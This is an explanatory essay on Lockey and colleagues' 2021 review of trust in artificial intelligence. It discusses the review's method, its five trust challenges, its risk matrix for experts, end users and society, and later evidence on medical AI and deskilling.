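# Lockey, Gillespie, Holm and Someh's 2021 review of trust in artificial intelligence

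## What is this paper, and how was the review done?

*A Review of Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) surveys research on why people do or don't trust AI systems. Steven Lockey, Nicole Gillespie, Daniel Holm and Ida Asadi Someh, all of the University of Queensland in Australia, wrote it for the 54th Hawaii International Conference on System Sciences (HICSS), an annual meeting of information systems researchers. Jarvenpaa (2020), in *HICSS Minitrack Advances in Trust Research*, had invited papers for a session on trust and AI in organisations. The conference took place online from 4 to 9 January 2021, and the paper is on pages 5463 to 5472 of the proceedings.

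The review shared a small session with two other papers. Blomqvist, Möhlmann and Jarvenpaa (2021) opened the session with a four-page paper, *Introduction to the Minitrack on Advances in Trust Research*. The session's online collection, ScholarSpace's *Advances in Trust Research*, includes summaries of the other two papers. One reports an experiment with 160 people on chatbots for loan applications, and the other discusses employees who answer to a human boss and an algorithm at once. Each deals with one setting, whereas Lockey and colleagues were trying to review the whole field.

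Lockey, Gillespie, Holm and Someh reviewed research on trust in AI because trust affects whether people use the technology. The European Commission's expert group on AI had argued that people will not take up systems that prove unworthy of trust, and that much of the benefit of AI would then go unrealised. Other researchers had already found that trust predicts willingness to use product recommendation agents, AI-enabled banking and self-driving cars. Much less was known about what raises or lowers trust. The research was scattered across computer science, ergonomics, psychology, medicine, law and business, and little of it covered who bears which risk. If a diagnostic system makes a mistake, for example, the doctor who relied on it risks a damaged reputation and perhaps a lawsuit, while the patient risks the wrong treatment.

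Lockey and colleagues sorted the literature under five "trust challenges" (transparency, accuracy, automation, anthropomorphism and mass data extraction). They then made a table of what each challenge puts at risk for professionals who work with AI, the people its decisions affect, and society.

### What the authors mean by trust

Lockey and colleagues take their definition of trust almost unchanged from research on organisations. In *Not So Different After All*, Rousseau et al. (1998) defined trust as a psychological state in which one intends to accept vulnerability because one has positive expectations of another's intentions or behaviour. Lockey and colleagues widen "another" to any entity, giving an AI system as their example.

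Trust differs from approval because it involves accepting vulnerability. A person can admire a self-driving car in a showroom without trusting it. Trusting it means intending to let it drive, knowing that a mistake could hurt them. The authors hold that trust is relevant only when misplacing it could do harm.

People run the risk because they have positive expectations. Some researchers have denied that anyone can have the right sort of expectations about a machine, arguing that only people can bear us good or ill will. McKnight, Carter and Clay (2009), in *Trust in Technology*, responded with the example of a brain surgeon. Nearly every surgeon means well, so a patient who trusts one is relying mainly on skill, and a machine can have something like skill even though it has no will. They matched each quality that people look for in a person with a counterpart in technology: competence with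 functionality (the system has the features the job needs), integrity with reliability (it works consistently), and benevolence with helpfulness, by which they meant something modest, like a good help menu.

Lockey and colleagues take this list from a later paper by McKnight. They restate it as the expectation that a system will be useful and reliable and will work as intended, leaving out the help menu. If a machine has no will, the word "intentions" in their definition can apply only to the people behind it, and a customer's trust in a bank's chatbot may really be trust in the bank.

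The expectations also need grounds. Lockey and colleagues write that trusting without "good reasons" is not trust but hope or blind faith. The phrase "good reasons" comes from *Trust as a Social Reality*, by the sociologists Lewis and Weigert (1985), who placed trust somewhere between complete knowledge and complete ignorance. Someone who knew everything would not need trust, and someone who knew nothing could only gamble. For Lewis and Weigert, trust is based on evidence but always goes beyond it.

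Lewis and Weigert also argued that trust without feeling is reduced to cold calculation, and that leaving out either feeling or reason distorts the analysis. They treated trust as a property of relationships and groups, whereas Lockey and colleagues define it as an individual's state of mind. The borrowed phrase serves its purpose in the review, but Lockey and colleagues leave out the theory around it, and the missing part about feeling matters for their disagreement with an earlier review, described below.

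The authors also follow trust research in asking who is trusting, whom or what they trust, and what they stand to lose. What people stand to lose affects which signs of trustworthiness they look for, so a professional who must defend a system's output to others will probably attend to different cues from a customer affected by it. A finding about students may therefore not carry over to doctors, which is why the authors set out risks separately for each group.

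### What counts as AI

Lockey and colleagues use the 2019 definition of AI from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation: "a machine-based system that can, for a given set of human-defined objectives," produce predictions, recommendations or decisions that affect its surroundings, with varying degrees of autonomy. They say AI experts had recently recommended this definition, and cite one paper, *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (2019), for which Krafft, Young and colleagues surveyed two samples of AI researchers (98 and 86 people) and read 40 policy documents. Most of the researchers who gave or chose a definition preferred one about how well a system reasons or performs its task. The policy documents tended to define AI by comparing it with human thought or behaviour, and 15 of the 40 made recommendations about AI without defining it.

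Krafft and colleagues then recommended the OECD wording, saying that it covers systems already in use, that lay readers can follow it and that regulators can apply it. This was their own judgement, not the result of a poll, so "AI experts" overstates its weight a little. The wording is still a sensible choice for a review meant to cover all forms of AI, though it is very broad. Krafft and colleagues point out that it includes automated licence-plate readers, because their output influences what police officers do.

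### The search and the sample

The search was narrower than the definition. Lockey and colleagues used two databases, Web of Science, which spans disciplines, and EBSCO's Business Source Complete, which covers business and management. They searched for "trust", with a wildcard on either side to include words such as "distrust" and "trustworthy", together with "Artificial Intelligence", "Machine Learning" or "Deep Learning". Peer-reviewed journal articles, conference papers and book chapters published since 2000 were eligible. They then checked the reference lists of recent reviews on trust in AI, robots and automation, and of some highly cited papers, and added any work that met the same conditions.

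The review included papers that examined antecedents of trust in AI, through argument or data, and used a commonly accepted concept of trust. Lockey and colleagues excluded irrelevant results from the wildcard search, such as articles on trust funds and on NHS trusts, the bodies that run British hospitals. They also excluded work on computational trust (roughly, trust as a quantity that software calculates), articles in which trust was a side issue, and empirical papers that mentioned trust without measuring it.

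That left 102 articles, of which 58 (57%) were empirical and 44 (43%) were conceptual, meaning they made arguments without presenting new data. Of the empirical papers, 47 were experiments and only one used mixed methods. The search went back to 2000, but the earliest article dates from 2005, and 71% of the articles appeared in 2016 or later.

### How it differs from earlier reviews

The authors claim that their review differs from previous work in four ways: it organises the literature around the five challenges, includes only studies that treat trust in line with established definitions, covers every form of AI, and considers conceptual and empirical work together. Two earlier meta-analyses had pooled results on what affects trust, but Hancock and colleagues' 2011 analysis dealt with robots and Schaefer and colleagues' 2016 analysis dealt with automation.

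The main contrast is with Glikson and Woolley's 2020 review of empirical research in the *Academy of Management Annals*. They organised their material by whether people meet the AI as a robot, as a virtual agent such as a character on a screen, or embedded out of sight in another product. Their most striking result was that trust in robots tends to start low and rise, while trust in virtual and embedded AI more often starts high and falls.

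Lockey and colleagues do not dispute the pattern, but they object that some of the studies behind it measured something other than trust. They cite one study of emotional response to a robot, another of attraction to an agent, and a third of general perceptions of AI. Museum visitors, for example, might like a virtual guide whose directions they would never follow, so asking whether they like it doesn't measure whether they trust it. That makes it hard to tell which features of a system produce trust and which only make it likeable.

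This point about measurement seems right, but it is less clear how much the fault affects the earlier review's findings. Three examples do not show how many of its studies share the fault, or whether the robot pattern would remain without the doubtful ones. Lockey and colleagues also rely on Lewis and Weigert's "good reasons", but Lewis and Weigert insisted that trust has an emotional base as well as a rational one. The two positions are compatible, since feeling may be part of trust even if a measure of feeling is not a measure of trust. Still, excluding studies of emotion could also remove some evidence on how trust in AI forms, and the authors do not discuss that risk.

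It is also unclear whether they applied the filter evenly. For instance, to support keeping doctors in charge of medical AI, they cite experiments on people's reluctance to *use* care from an AI provider. Reluctance to use something may come from distrust, but it may also come from habit or price, and by their own definition it is not the same as distrust.

### Limits of the method

Lockey and colleagues do not report how many articles the search first returned, so readers cannot tell how strict the screening was. They also do not give the date of the search or say whether it covered titles, abstracts or full texts. They print the search string without brackets, and read literally it could return every article on machine learning, whether or not it mentions trust. Presumably they grouped the three AI terms together, but anyone repeating the search would have to guess.

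The sorting is even harder to check, because Lockey and colleagues do not say who read the articles, whether two people judged each one, how they settled disagreements, or how they arrived at five challenges. They write that the five capture "the large majority" of the articles but give no figure. By contrast, Krafft and colleagues had three people classify definitions of AI independently and reported that at least two of them agreed in 95% of cases. In fairness, Lockey and colleagues never call their review systematic. They call it an "organizing review", meant to put a literature in order. The five challenges are best read as a useful arrangement by people who know the field, and another team might well have arranged the same 102 articles differently.

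A problem that is probably more serious is that the search terms omit "robot", "automation" and "algorithm", though the review's definition of AI covers many systems that researchers describe in those words. An experiment on trust in an automated cockpit aid or an algorithmic forecast could fall within the subject and never use the phrase "artificial intelligence". Checking reference lists recovers some of these studies, and the review does include robot studies. But that method finds only what earlier reviewers had found and cited, and it misses recent papers most of all. The omissions may also distort the sample's age. Perhaps 71% of the articles date from 2016 or later partly because researchers had by then started to call their subject AI.

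The paper does not include a full list of the 102 articles it reviewed. Its bibliography also has 102 entries, but the match is a coincidence, since they include works from 1960, 1978 and 1985, well before the review's cut-off of 2000, along with policy documents and a *New Yorker* article. According to a note at the end, lack of space allowed only a selection of references, and the full list is available from Lockey on request. There are also errors in the reference numbering. The reference for a finding about a care robot leads to a paper on monitoring patients with big data, and the robot study whose title fits is eighteen entries further down.

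The review appeared almost two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so its sample contains no research on public chatbots built on large language models. By May 2024, Jarvenpaa's (2024) call for the same conference session, *HICSS 2025 MINITRACK*, named ChatGPT among the technologies of interest. The OECD's member countries also approved a revised definition of AI in November 2023, according to an OECD (2024) memorandum. The new text drops "human-defined" and adds "content" to the list of outputs, to clarify that it covers systems that produce text, images or video.

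The old wording did not strictly exclude such systems, and some of the review's material on human-like agents is clearly relevant to them. But many of the experiments in the sample used a system with one job, such as driving a car, grading an essay or recommending a product, and participants could judge how well it did that job. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash, a lease and a recipe has no single record of performance to judge it by, and the 102 articles contain no direct evidence about what trust is based on in that case.

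## What are the five trust challenges, and what did the evidence show?

Lockey and colleagues call a feature of AI a "trust challenge" when it makes trust harder or riskier than it was with earlier technology. For most of the five, they report one simple finding that most of the research supports, such as that people trust accurate systems more, and then one or two studies that don't fit. The simple findings mostly hold up, but the exceptions are harder to interpret, often because of what the researchers measured. The review required studies to measure trust, yet several of the results it relies on are about whether people obeyed a machine or chose to use it, and people can do either without trusting it.

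### Transparency and explainability

Deep learning systems do not show how they reach their outputs, so people call them black boxes. The most accurate models also tend to be the hardest to explain, so developers may have to give up some accuracy to get a clear explanation. Most of the articles that Lockey and colleagues reviewed on this challenge argue or show that explanation raises trust. In military experiments, for example, people trusted AI agents more when the agents were more transparent, and explanations raised trust in the results of a tool for planning product releases.

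Kizilcec's *How Much Information?* (2016) found that the amount of explanation affects trust. The participants were 103 people on an online course who had submitted an essay for other students to grade. An algorithm adjusted the grades to allow for harsh or inaccurate markers. Kizilcec randomly assigned each learner to one of three messages: the grade alone, the grade with a short account of the adjustment, or the grade with that account, the raw marks and how the algorithm had changed them. The learners had also graded their own essays, which showed who had received a lower grade than expected. The table gives average trust on a scale from 0 to 6.

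| Message | Grade lower than expected | Grade about as expected |
|---|---|---|
| Grade only | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| Grade and procedure | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| Grade, procedure and raw marks | 2.77 | 3.89 |

Explaining the grading procedure closed the gap in trust between disappointed and satisfied learners, but also showing them their raw marks reopened it. Kizilcec suggests that the extra detail either confused people or drew their attention back to a result that looked unfair. Lockey and colleagues write that information about the outcome "did not enhance trust". This understates the finding, because disappointed learners who saw both the explanation and the marks trusted the system about as little as those who saw only the grade.

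This experiment has some problems as evidence about trust in AI. The trust score averages learners' answers to four questions about how well they understood the grading, how fair it was, how accurate it was, and how much they trusted their peers to grade them fairly. Only the last is about trust, and it concerns trust in other students. Learners also reported better understanding when they saw the procedure alone than when they saw the raw marks too, so part of the difference in "trust" may be a difference in understanding. The marks came from people, although Lockey and colleagues describe the system as an AI grading tool. The experiment is decent evidence that too much detail can backfire, but it needs repeating because each message went to only 30 to 39 learners.

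Some researchers also see transparency as a cure for overtrust, meaning trust that goes beyond what a system's capabilities warrant. Others warn that explanations can cause overtrust, particularly when a wrong answer comes with a plausible explanation, or when a company writes the explanation for its own benefit. Lockey and colleagues support the warning with the "Copy Machine" study that Langer and colleagues published in 1978, in which people were more likely to comply with a request if it came with an explanation, even one that contained no legitimate reason. Lockey and colleagues later cite the same study for the claim that people can misplace trust in inaccurate AI systems because of "nonsensical explanations". The study cannot show this, because it involved no AI and measured compliance with other people's requests.

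A later experiment with a language model provides more relevant evidence. Hedrih (2025), in *Startling study finds people overtrust AI-generated medical advice*, reported that people could not tell the model's medical answers from a doctor's. They rated the model's accurate answers highest, but its low-accuracy answers about the same as the doctor's. Digital Health Insights, apparently describing the same experiment, reported that people said they would follow the mistaken advice at least as readily as a doctor's, and suggested that smooth, jargon-free explanations were the reason. This supports the 2021 warning about plausible explanations, though the experiment compared sources of advice and did not test the effect of explanations separately.

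Lockey and colleagues also interpreted the evidence as showing that the type of transparency matters as well as the amount, which has since become a research topic of its own. In *Three Essays on Trust in Artificial Intelligence in the Organizational Context*, Yu (2025) separates how much a system discloses from how accurate, clear and personalised the information is, and studies both in two experiments on career advice.

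### Accuracy and reliability

An AI system can have a good overall record and still make most of its mistakes about the same group of people. Lockey and colleagues cite a study in which facial analysis software misclassified darker-skinned women significantly more often than lighter-skinned men. They conclude that high accuracy may not be enough to earn trust if the system is unfair.

Several experiments found that trust falls as a system's performance gets worse, and early failures may damage trust more than later ones. To trust a system, people also have to believe it is accurate. In one street-based game, teams regularly mistrusted and ignored automated advice that was entirely correct, even though the organisers had told them it was vital to their progress. Familiarity seems to help, and Lockey and colleagues treat it as a general remedy outside the five challenges, citing work on pedestrians'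 encounters with self-driving cars and on drivers' use of a Tesla's self-parking feature.

*Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?* (Salem, Lakatos and colleagues, 2015) tested whether people would trust a robot that made obvious mistakes. Forty people came one at a time to a house at the University of Hertfordshire, supposedly to have lunch with a friend. The friend was out, and a robot met them instead. The robot worked properly in one condition, while in the other it sometimes moved in the wrong direction and carried out the wrong command. In both conditions, it then asked each participant to throw away a pile of unopened letters, pour orange juice into a plant, and use the friend's laptop to look up a recipe, logging in with a password it gave them.

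People who met the faulty robot rated it as less trustworthy, but they were about as willing as other participants to do what it asked. Their willingness depended instead on the kind of request, for instance whether they could undo the result.

Lockey and colleagues conclude from this and similar work that the relationship between accuracy and trust "is not straightforward". But in this experiment, as in other studies, people trusted the robot less when it made mistakes. They didn't comply with it any less, so the surprising result concerns the link between trust and behaviour rather than the one between accuracy and trust.

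Salem and colleagues, in *Towards Safe and Trustworthy Social Robots* (2015), then analysed the participants' explanations. Of the 40 participants, 26 said, in effect, that they were just following instructions, 8 referred to being in an experiment, and 6 expressed regret. Some mentioned Milgram's experiments on obedience to authority, and some saw the robot as an extension of the researchers, so they may have been trusting the university or just being polite to it. One reviewer of the original paper objected that trust requires people to have something at stake, and the participants had little to lose because the letters and the plant belonged to someone else. A more dangerous experiment would measure trust better, but an ethics board would be unlikely to approve it.

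Recent work on medical AI supports the 2021 review's main finding. Researchers at two Michigan universities presented US adults with medical AI scenarios, and accuracy mattered more than any other attribute, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *Survey Finds Patients More Likely to Trust Medical AI* (2026). Ana Bracic, one of the researchers, told EndoAI (2026) that this surprised the team. They measured how each feature changed people's choices and trust, instead of asking people what they thought was important.

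Accuracy mattered a lot in these scenarios, but people in the other medical experiment rated inaccurate advice as highly as a doctor's. The results probably differ because the scenarios described how well the AI performed, while the people reading medical advice had to judge its quality for themselves. This fits the point from the street game that accuracy affects trust only as far as people can perceive it.

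### Automation

Management advice usually favours augmentation, in which people and machines do a task together, over automation, in which the machine does it without direct human involvement. Lockey and colleagues doubt that the two are easy to separate. For example, experts who help choose the variables a system uses could be helping to automate their own jobs, because the system then runs alone until conditions change and it needs them again.

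Most of the work on trust and automation in high-risk settings was conceptual. In medicine, researchers worried that AI would weaken the bond between doctor and patient, and proposed keeping a doctor "in the loop" with the final say. The main empirical support comes from *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge, 2019), a series of studies in which people were less likely to use care from an AI provider than from a comparable human one, and would pay less for it. Longoni and colleagues attributed much of this to "uniqueness neglect", the worry that a machine will overlook what is particular about a patient.

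Lockey and colleagues say these experiments found a reluctance to use medical AI "except when" it supported a human's decision, but there were other exceptions. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2020) noted in a reply to critics, *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision*, that the reluctance also disappeared when the AI tailored its care to the individual.

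Better performance could also outweigh it. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, reexamined three of the studies, in which people compared two providers on a seven-point scale where 4 meant no preference. Whenever the AI was more accurate than the human, average ratings favoured the AI, ranging from 4.64 to 5.97. People's preference for a more accurate AI was weaker than their preference for a more accurate human.

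Longoni and colleagues replied that they meant only that people prefer a human when all else is equal. They pointed to another study, in which people chose among providers that differed in type, accuracy and price. Whether the provider was human mattered most, followed closely by accuracy, with price well behind. But accuracy ranged only from 81% to 87%, so a bigger gap might well have changed the order. Pezzo and Beckstead seem to be right about what the data show, and Longoni and colleagues largely accept their point.

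These studies measured use, choice, willingness to pay and adherence to advice. These outcomes are easily confused with trust, as in NYU Stern's *Patients Are Resistant to Medical AI and Prefer Human Medical Providers*, which describes patients as "less likely to trust AI". Uniqueness neglect is closer to trust, because it is a doubt about whether the system will do its job properly for the person concerned.

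Other findings are mixed. One study found that professional investors trusted fully automated advisers more than human ones, while other research suggests that over-reliance is mostly a problem among novices and that experts are less willing to trust AI. Lockey and colleagues also report that people trusted a robot more when its level of automation adapted to the situation than when it was fixed or absent. They give no reference number for this finding. The source is probably a 2011 paper by de Visser and Parasuraman on adaptive aiding, which appears in the bibliography but is never cited in the text.

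The newer evidence supports keeping a human involved, with some qualifications. In the Michigan researchers' study, reported by Healthcare Purchasing News, having a clinician present raised the likelihood of choosing an AI-assisted visit by 18.4%. However, *Psychological Responses to and Acceptance of Medical AI*, a University of Washington thesis, concludes that adding a human reviewer may not be enough to settle patients' concerns. Dolan (2026), in *People trust human nurses more than AI*, reported that people in one study found nurses' health advice more credible than AI's, though the advice itself often mattered more than who gave it.

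The largest body of evidence is a meta-analysis of 163 studies with more than 80,000 participants, summarised in MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no*. People preferred AI only when they saw it as more capable than a human and did not think the task called for personal treatment. This agrees with Longoni and colleagues on uniqueness and with Pezzo and Beckstead on performance. It also suggests that "human in the loop" is too simple a rule, since people may be happy without the human when a task is impersonal and the machine is better at it.

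### Anthropomorphism and embodiment

Designers can give an AI system a name, a voice, a face or a body. Lockey and colleagues report that such features broadly increase trust in self-driving cars and virtual agents, and that a physical form helps mainly by making an agent feel socially present. But these features may also lead people to overestimate what the system can do, and its makers could use them to manipulate people.

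Waytz, Heafner and Epley ran one of the main experiments behind this finding, reported in *The Mind in the Machine* (2014). They put 100 people in a driving simulator. Some drove an ordinary car and some had a car that could steer and control its own speed. The rest had the same self-driving car with a name (Iris), a female gender and a recorded human voice. The experimenter read much the same script to people in the plain self-driving car, so the two self-driving groups received similar information. During the second drive, another vehicle pulled out and hit them in a crash the researchers had designed to be almost unavoidable.

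On the overall measure, people trusted Iris more than the plain self-driving car, by about half a standard deviation. But that measure combines people's answers to eight questions about trust with two of their reactions to the crash, the change in their heart rate and how startled they looked on video. On the questions alone, the difference between the two self-driving cars was small enough to be due to chance (p = 0.14), but people with Iris were clearly calmer in the crash. Waytz and colleagues reasoned that someone who trusts a car will be more relaxed in an accident, which is plausible, but a pleasant voice might also relax people without changing what they expect of the car. The questions fit the review's definition of trust better than heart rate does.

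Lockey and colleagues cite only one experiment that goes against the general trend. In *Appearance of a Robot Affects the Impact of its Behaviour*, Złotowski, Sumioka and colleagues (2016) varied how a companion robot looked and behaved over repeated interactions. Participants saw a highly human-like robot as less trustworthy and less empathetic than a more machine-like one. The review gives the wrong reference number for this finding, which makes the main contrary evidence hard to check.

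The two experiments don't directly contradict each other, because Waytz and colleagues added a name and a voice to a car, whereas Złotowski and colleagues changed the appearance of a robot that people met several times. A voice may well help even if a nearly human body puts people off, but two studies of such different machines can't establish this.

Human-likeness may also affect whether trust survives poor performance. In one study that Lockey and colleagues describe, people initially expected less of a human-like virtual agent than of a machine-like one, but lost less trust in it when its performance got worse. They call this "trust resilience", though trust that survives bad performance may just be overtrust. Lockey and colleagues give no reference number for this result either, and no title in their bibliography clearly matches it, so it deserves less weight than the others.

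Research on chatbots is still inconclusive. *Trust in AI chatbots* (Ng and Zhang, 2025) reviews 40 articles and reports that researchers define and measure trust inconsistently. This supports Lockey and colleagues' similar complaint about earlier work more than their view that human-like features build trust. Yu's thesis, which includes a meta-analysis of 592 effect sizes from 104 articles, examines possible reasons why results differ, including the choice of trust measure and whether the AI has a body.

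### Mass data extraction

AI systems that learn from data need a lot of it, and companies often collect it without giving much in return or getting real consent. The main concern for trust is privacy. People usually say they value privacy but don't always act that way, so it's hard to know what their survey answers about it predict.

This challenge has the least evidence. Lockey and colleagues say the research was mainly conceptual, with scholars discussing the ethics of data collection in medicine, virtual agents and smart cities. One proposal was to let organisations analyse citizens' data but not take it away.

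The main empirical study they cite is a 2018 paper by Kaur and Rampersad on driverless cars. People who had few concerns about the cars collecting their location or being used for surveillance were more likely to trust them. Lockey and colleagues report only an association, which could run in either direction. Worrying about surveillance may reduce trust, but people who already trust the car, or the company behind it, may also worry less about what it records.

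In an experiment on virtual agents, participants were more willing to share private data with an agent that could speak and move around naturally than with one that spoke but stayed still. They were also more confident that the moving agent would respect their privacy, though an agent's movements give no indication of where their data will go. If this holds more widely, a company could use animation to make people more confident about their privacy without protecting their data any better.

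The University of Michigan's more recent *Patients willing to accept AI as long as doctor is nearby* reported that people were more likely to trust and choose medical AI when its developers had used representative data. This finding concerns whether the data covered enough kinds of patient, not whether those patients had agreed to share their records, so it neither supports nor weakens the 2021 review's account of privacy and trust.

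## Who is at risk from each challenge, and what did the authors say would protect them?

The same feature of an AI system can harm different people in different ways. Lockey and colleagues set out these differences in a table they call a concept matrix, with a row for each of the five challenges and a column for each of three groups. Domain experts are professionals in the field where an organisation uses the AI, such as doctors working with a diagnostic system. They often supply knowledge to the system as well as use its output. End users are the people its output directly affects, such as patients, even if only their doctors use the system. The third group is society as a whole, including regulators.

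Each of the fifteen cells lists vulnerabilities, meaning what that group stands to lose by trusting a system that doesn't deserve it. The main ones, in simpler words, are:

| Challenge | Domain experts | End users | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Being unable to understand, explain or oversee the output | Not knowing how the system reaches decisions about them; being unable to give real consent or act on their own behalf | Knowledge and power in few hands; large numbers of people losing influence |
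| Accuracy | Having to answer for errors and unfairness; damage to reputation; legal action | Wrong or harmful results; discrimination | Entrenched bias and inequality; widespread harm to particular groups |
| Automation | Over-reliance; loss of skills, oversight, professional identity and work | Loss of dignity and human contact; over-reliance and loss of skills | Mass unemployment and loss of skills; less human connection; AI failures that set off others |
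| Anthropomorphism | Over-reliance | Manipulation by an agent they identify with; over-reliance; sharing too much | Manipulation of the same kind; effects on human connection and identity |
| Mass data extraction | Having to answer for privacy and the use of data; damage to reputation; legal action | Loss of privacy and control; misuse of their data, including to re-identify them | Mass surveillance; misuse of citizens' data; loss of privacy as a right; concentrated power |

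Lockey and colleagues also list manipulation by wrong explanations under transparency, and risks to psychological wellbeing under anthropomorphism. Both could affect experts as easily as end users.

The risks to experts are mostly professional. They could lose their skills, identity, reputation and legal safety. End users risk unfair treatment and loss of privacy, often without having agreed to either. Lockey and colleagues also worry about end users' dignity, because a system that ignores someone's circumstances treats them as a set of data points. They think this is worst for people who are already marginalised.

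Many of the risks to society are end users' risks on a larger scale. For example, a biased system that harms individual applicants can entrench inequality when it is used across a country. Other risks arise only at that scale, such as mass surveillance and the power that a few internet companies have built up. Those companies also know far more about AI than policymakers do, so regulation may continually lag behind the technology.

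### Three examples

A hypothetical medical case, not taken from the review, shows how the columns connect. A hospital's AI system compares a patient's records with a large database and advises against a biopsy. The doctor agrees, and the patient turns out to have cancer.

The doctor has to answer for a decision she may be unable to explain, because the system gave her a score without a reason. If she has relied on it for years, she may have become worse at spotting such cases herself. The patient gets treatment late, perhaps because the database contained few people like him. If he never knew that an AI system was involved, he had no chance to object or ask for a second opinion. If hundreds of hospitals use the same system, they will all miss the same kind of patient, and doctors who are out of practice will be slower to notice.

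Lockey and colleagues give the example of motor insurance, which involves both transparency and data extraction. Insurers purportedly use thousands of data points to judge how likely someone is to make a claim, including whether they drink tap or bottled water. An ordinary customer could not work out how the insurer reached its decision, and may not have agreed to the data collection. Lockey and colleagues add that companies can use AI to "nudge" customers in manipulative and intrusive ways.

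The insurance example also shows that the matrix doesn't fully match the review's definition of trust, which requires an intention to accept vulnerability. A customer who doesn't know that an algorithm is studying their drinking habits is vulnerable to it but isn't trusting it. Several of the end-user and society cells have the same problem. Mass surveillance, for instance, can harm people who deeply distrust the system that watches them. The matrix lists who can be hurt by AI, and only some of that harm comes from misplaced trust.

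Protecting one group can also create risks for another. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) aims to give European residents control over their personal data and requires organisations to build privacy into their systems from the start. Lockey and colleagues say that such laws may reduce the risks to end users and society but create new ones for the experts responsible for the data, who work under the threat of large fines. The general point is sound, though the GDPR fines the organisations that control or process data. An employed doctor would mostly be affected through her employer, and the matrix has no column for employers.

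### Familiarity and governance

One of the review's two general remedies is familiarity with AI systems, which tends to increase trust, but more trust does not necessarily protect people. If a system is unreliable, familiarity could worsen over-reliance, one of the risks in the matrix. Knowing more about AI may not be enough either. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and doctors' reasoning, describes a trial in which a model's wrong advice misled even physicians trained in AI.

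The other remedy is governance, by which Lockey and colleagues mean controls that make sure organisations develop and use AI in a trustworthy way. Some conceptual papers in the review treat governance as necessary for trust and propose that it should bring the affected groups together, help people find and remove bias, and make clear who controls personal data and what they may do with it. Lockey and colleagues also report the argument that making a system verifiably trustworthy may be more efficient than seeking an explanation for each output. This would suit the insurance customer, who could rely on an auditor without understanding the model.

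The strongest evidence for governance comes from what the review calls "a recent national survey", which two of its own authors helped to run. Lockey, Gillespie and Curtis (2020) surveyed 2,575 Australians in June and July 2020 for *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, a report published with the consulting firm KPMG. The sample matched the population on age, gender and state. Only 31% were willing to trust AI systems in general, 39% were unwilling and the rest were neutral. Almost everyone (96%) expected AI to be regulated, but 45% disagreed that existing laws and regulations were enough to make it safe, and another 20% were ambivalent.

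The researchers then used path analysis, drawing arrows between the things they had measured and estimating the strength of each. Belief that current safeguards were adequate had by far the strongest link to trust, at 0.50. People who thought AI's effects on society were unpredictable trusted it less (-0.20). Those who expected it to create more jobs than it destroyed trusted it more (0.17), as did people familiar with it (0.13). The researchers call these four beliefs "drivers" of trust and conclude that stronger regulation is a clear way to increase trust.

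The survey doesn't show this, because the researchers chose the direction of the arrows in their model, and answers collected at a single time can't confirm that choice. Someone who already trusts AI may assume that current law is adequate. Or a third factor, such as general confidence in Australian institutions, may make people more positive about both AI and the law. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), based on a 2023 survey of 1,099 Americans, starts from trust instead, using trust and perceived risk to predict support for slowing AI development and banning some advanced systems. This shows that researchers can reasonably draw the model either way, although it isn't an exact reversal, because supporting a ban is different from thinking current law is adequate.

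The question about safeguards also overlaps with trust, because it was about whether safeguards make AI safe, and believing AI is safe is a large part of trusting it. Some of the 0.50 may therefore reflect people giving similar answers to similar questions.

The survey measured beliefs about regulation and did not compare people's trust before and after a change in the law. In later research by the same team, reported by Melbourne Business School, only 30% of Australians thought current safeguards were adequate, and 90% were unaware of any law, regulation or policy on AI in their country. Better rules may therefore not change trust much unless people hear about them. In the same research, 83% said they would be more willing to trust AI systems with assurances in place, such as adherence to international standards, though people are often poor at predicting what would change their minds.

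The kind of regulation probably matters too. *Regulating for Trust*, a legal analysis, argues that rules about which tasks AI may do are more likely to influence trust than measures to make people aware of their tendency to defer to machines. If that's right, warning doctors about over-reliance would be one of the weaker options, even though over-reliance is among the main risks to experts. Regulation could still protect patients and customers from harm without changing how much they trust AI.

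### What the matrix leaves out

The matrix is a reasoned list of what Lockey and colleagues call "potential or actual" risks. They do not estimate how likely or serious each one is, so the matrix lists damage to a doctor's reputation alongside mass surveillance as if the two were comparable. It also does not separate harms that researchers have documented, such as bias in facial analysis software, from those they only fear. A hospital could use the matrix as a checklist, but not to decide which risk to tackle first.

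A bigger weakness is that the matrix has no column for developers or the organisations that deploy AI, although they usually decide what the system does, what data it collects and whether a human checks its output. They also risk losing money and their reputation. Sánchez notes that without AI, responsibility for a doctor's work lies with an identifiable clinician, but with AI it is spread across developers, deployers and users. In the matrix, accountability for accuracy and privacy falls on the expert, which could make a doctor look responsible for faults that only the developer could have fixed.

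Putting regulators under "society" causes a similar problem. A regulator that approves a dangerous system may lose its authority, while the public suffers the harm. Regulators can also demand information from a company, which citizens usually can't. Lockey and colleagues distinguish technology companies, policymakers and citizens when they discuss unequal knowledge, but their matrix leaves out the companies and combines the other two.

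### Do experts really lose their skills?

Loss of skill among experts is one of the easier risks to test. Lockey and colleagues support it with two 2018 papers on automation in knowledge work. Researchers have since studied it in hospitals, among doctors performing colonoscopies, who look for growths in the bowel and can have AI mark possible growths on the screen.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. From then on, the AI was on or off depending on the date. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the AI arrived,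 they found at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer) in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, working without it, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients. This fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

This result is worrying, but other things changed between the two periods. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of procedures rose from 795 to 1,382. The drop was also larger in the two clinics that had started with the highest detection rates, which would happen if those rates had been high partly by luck. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

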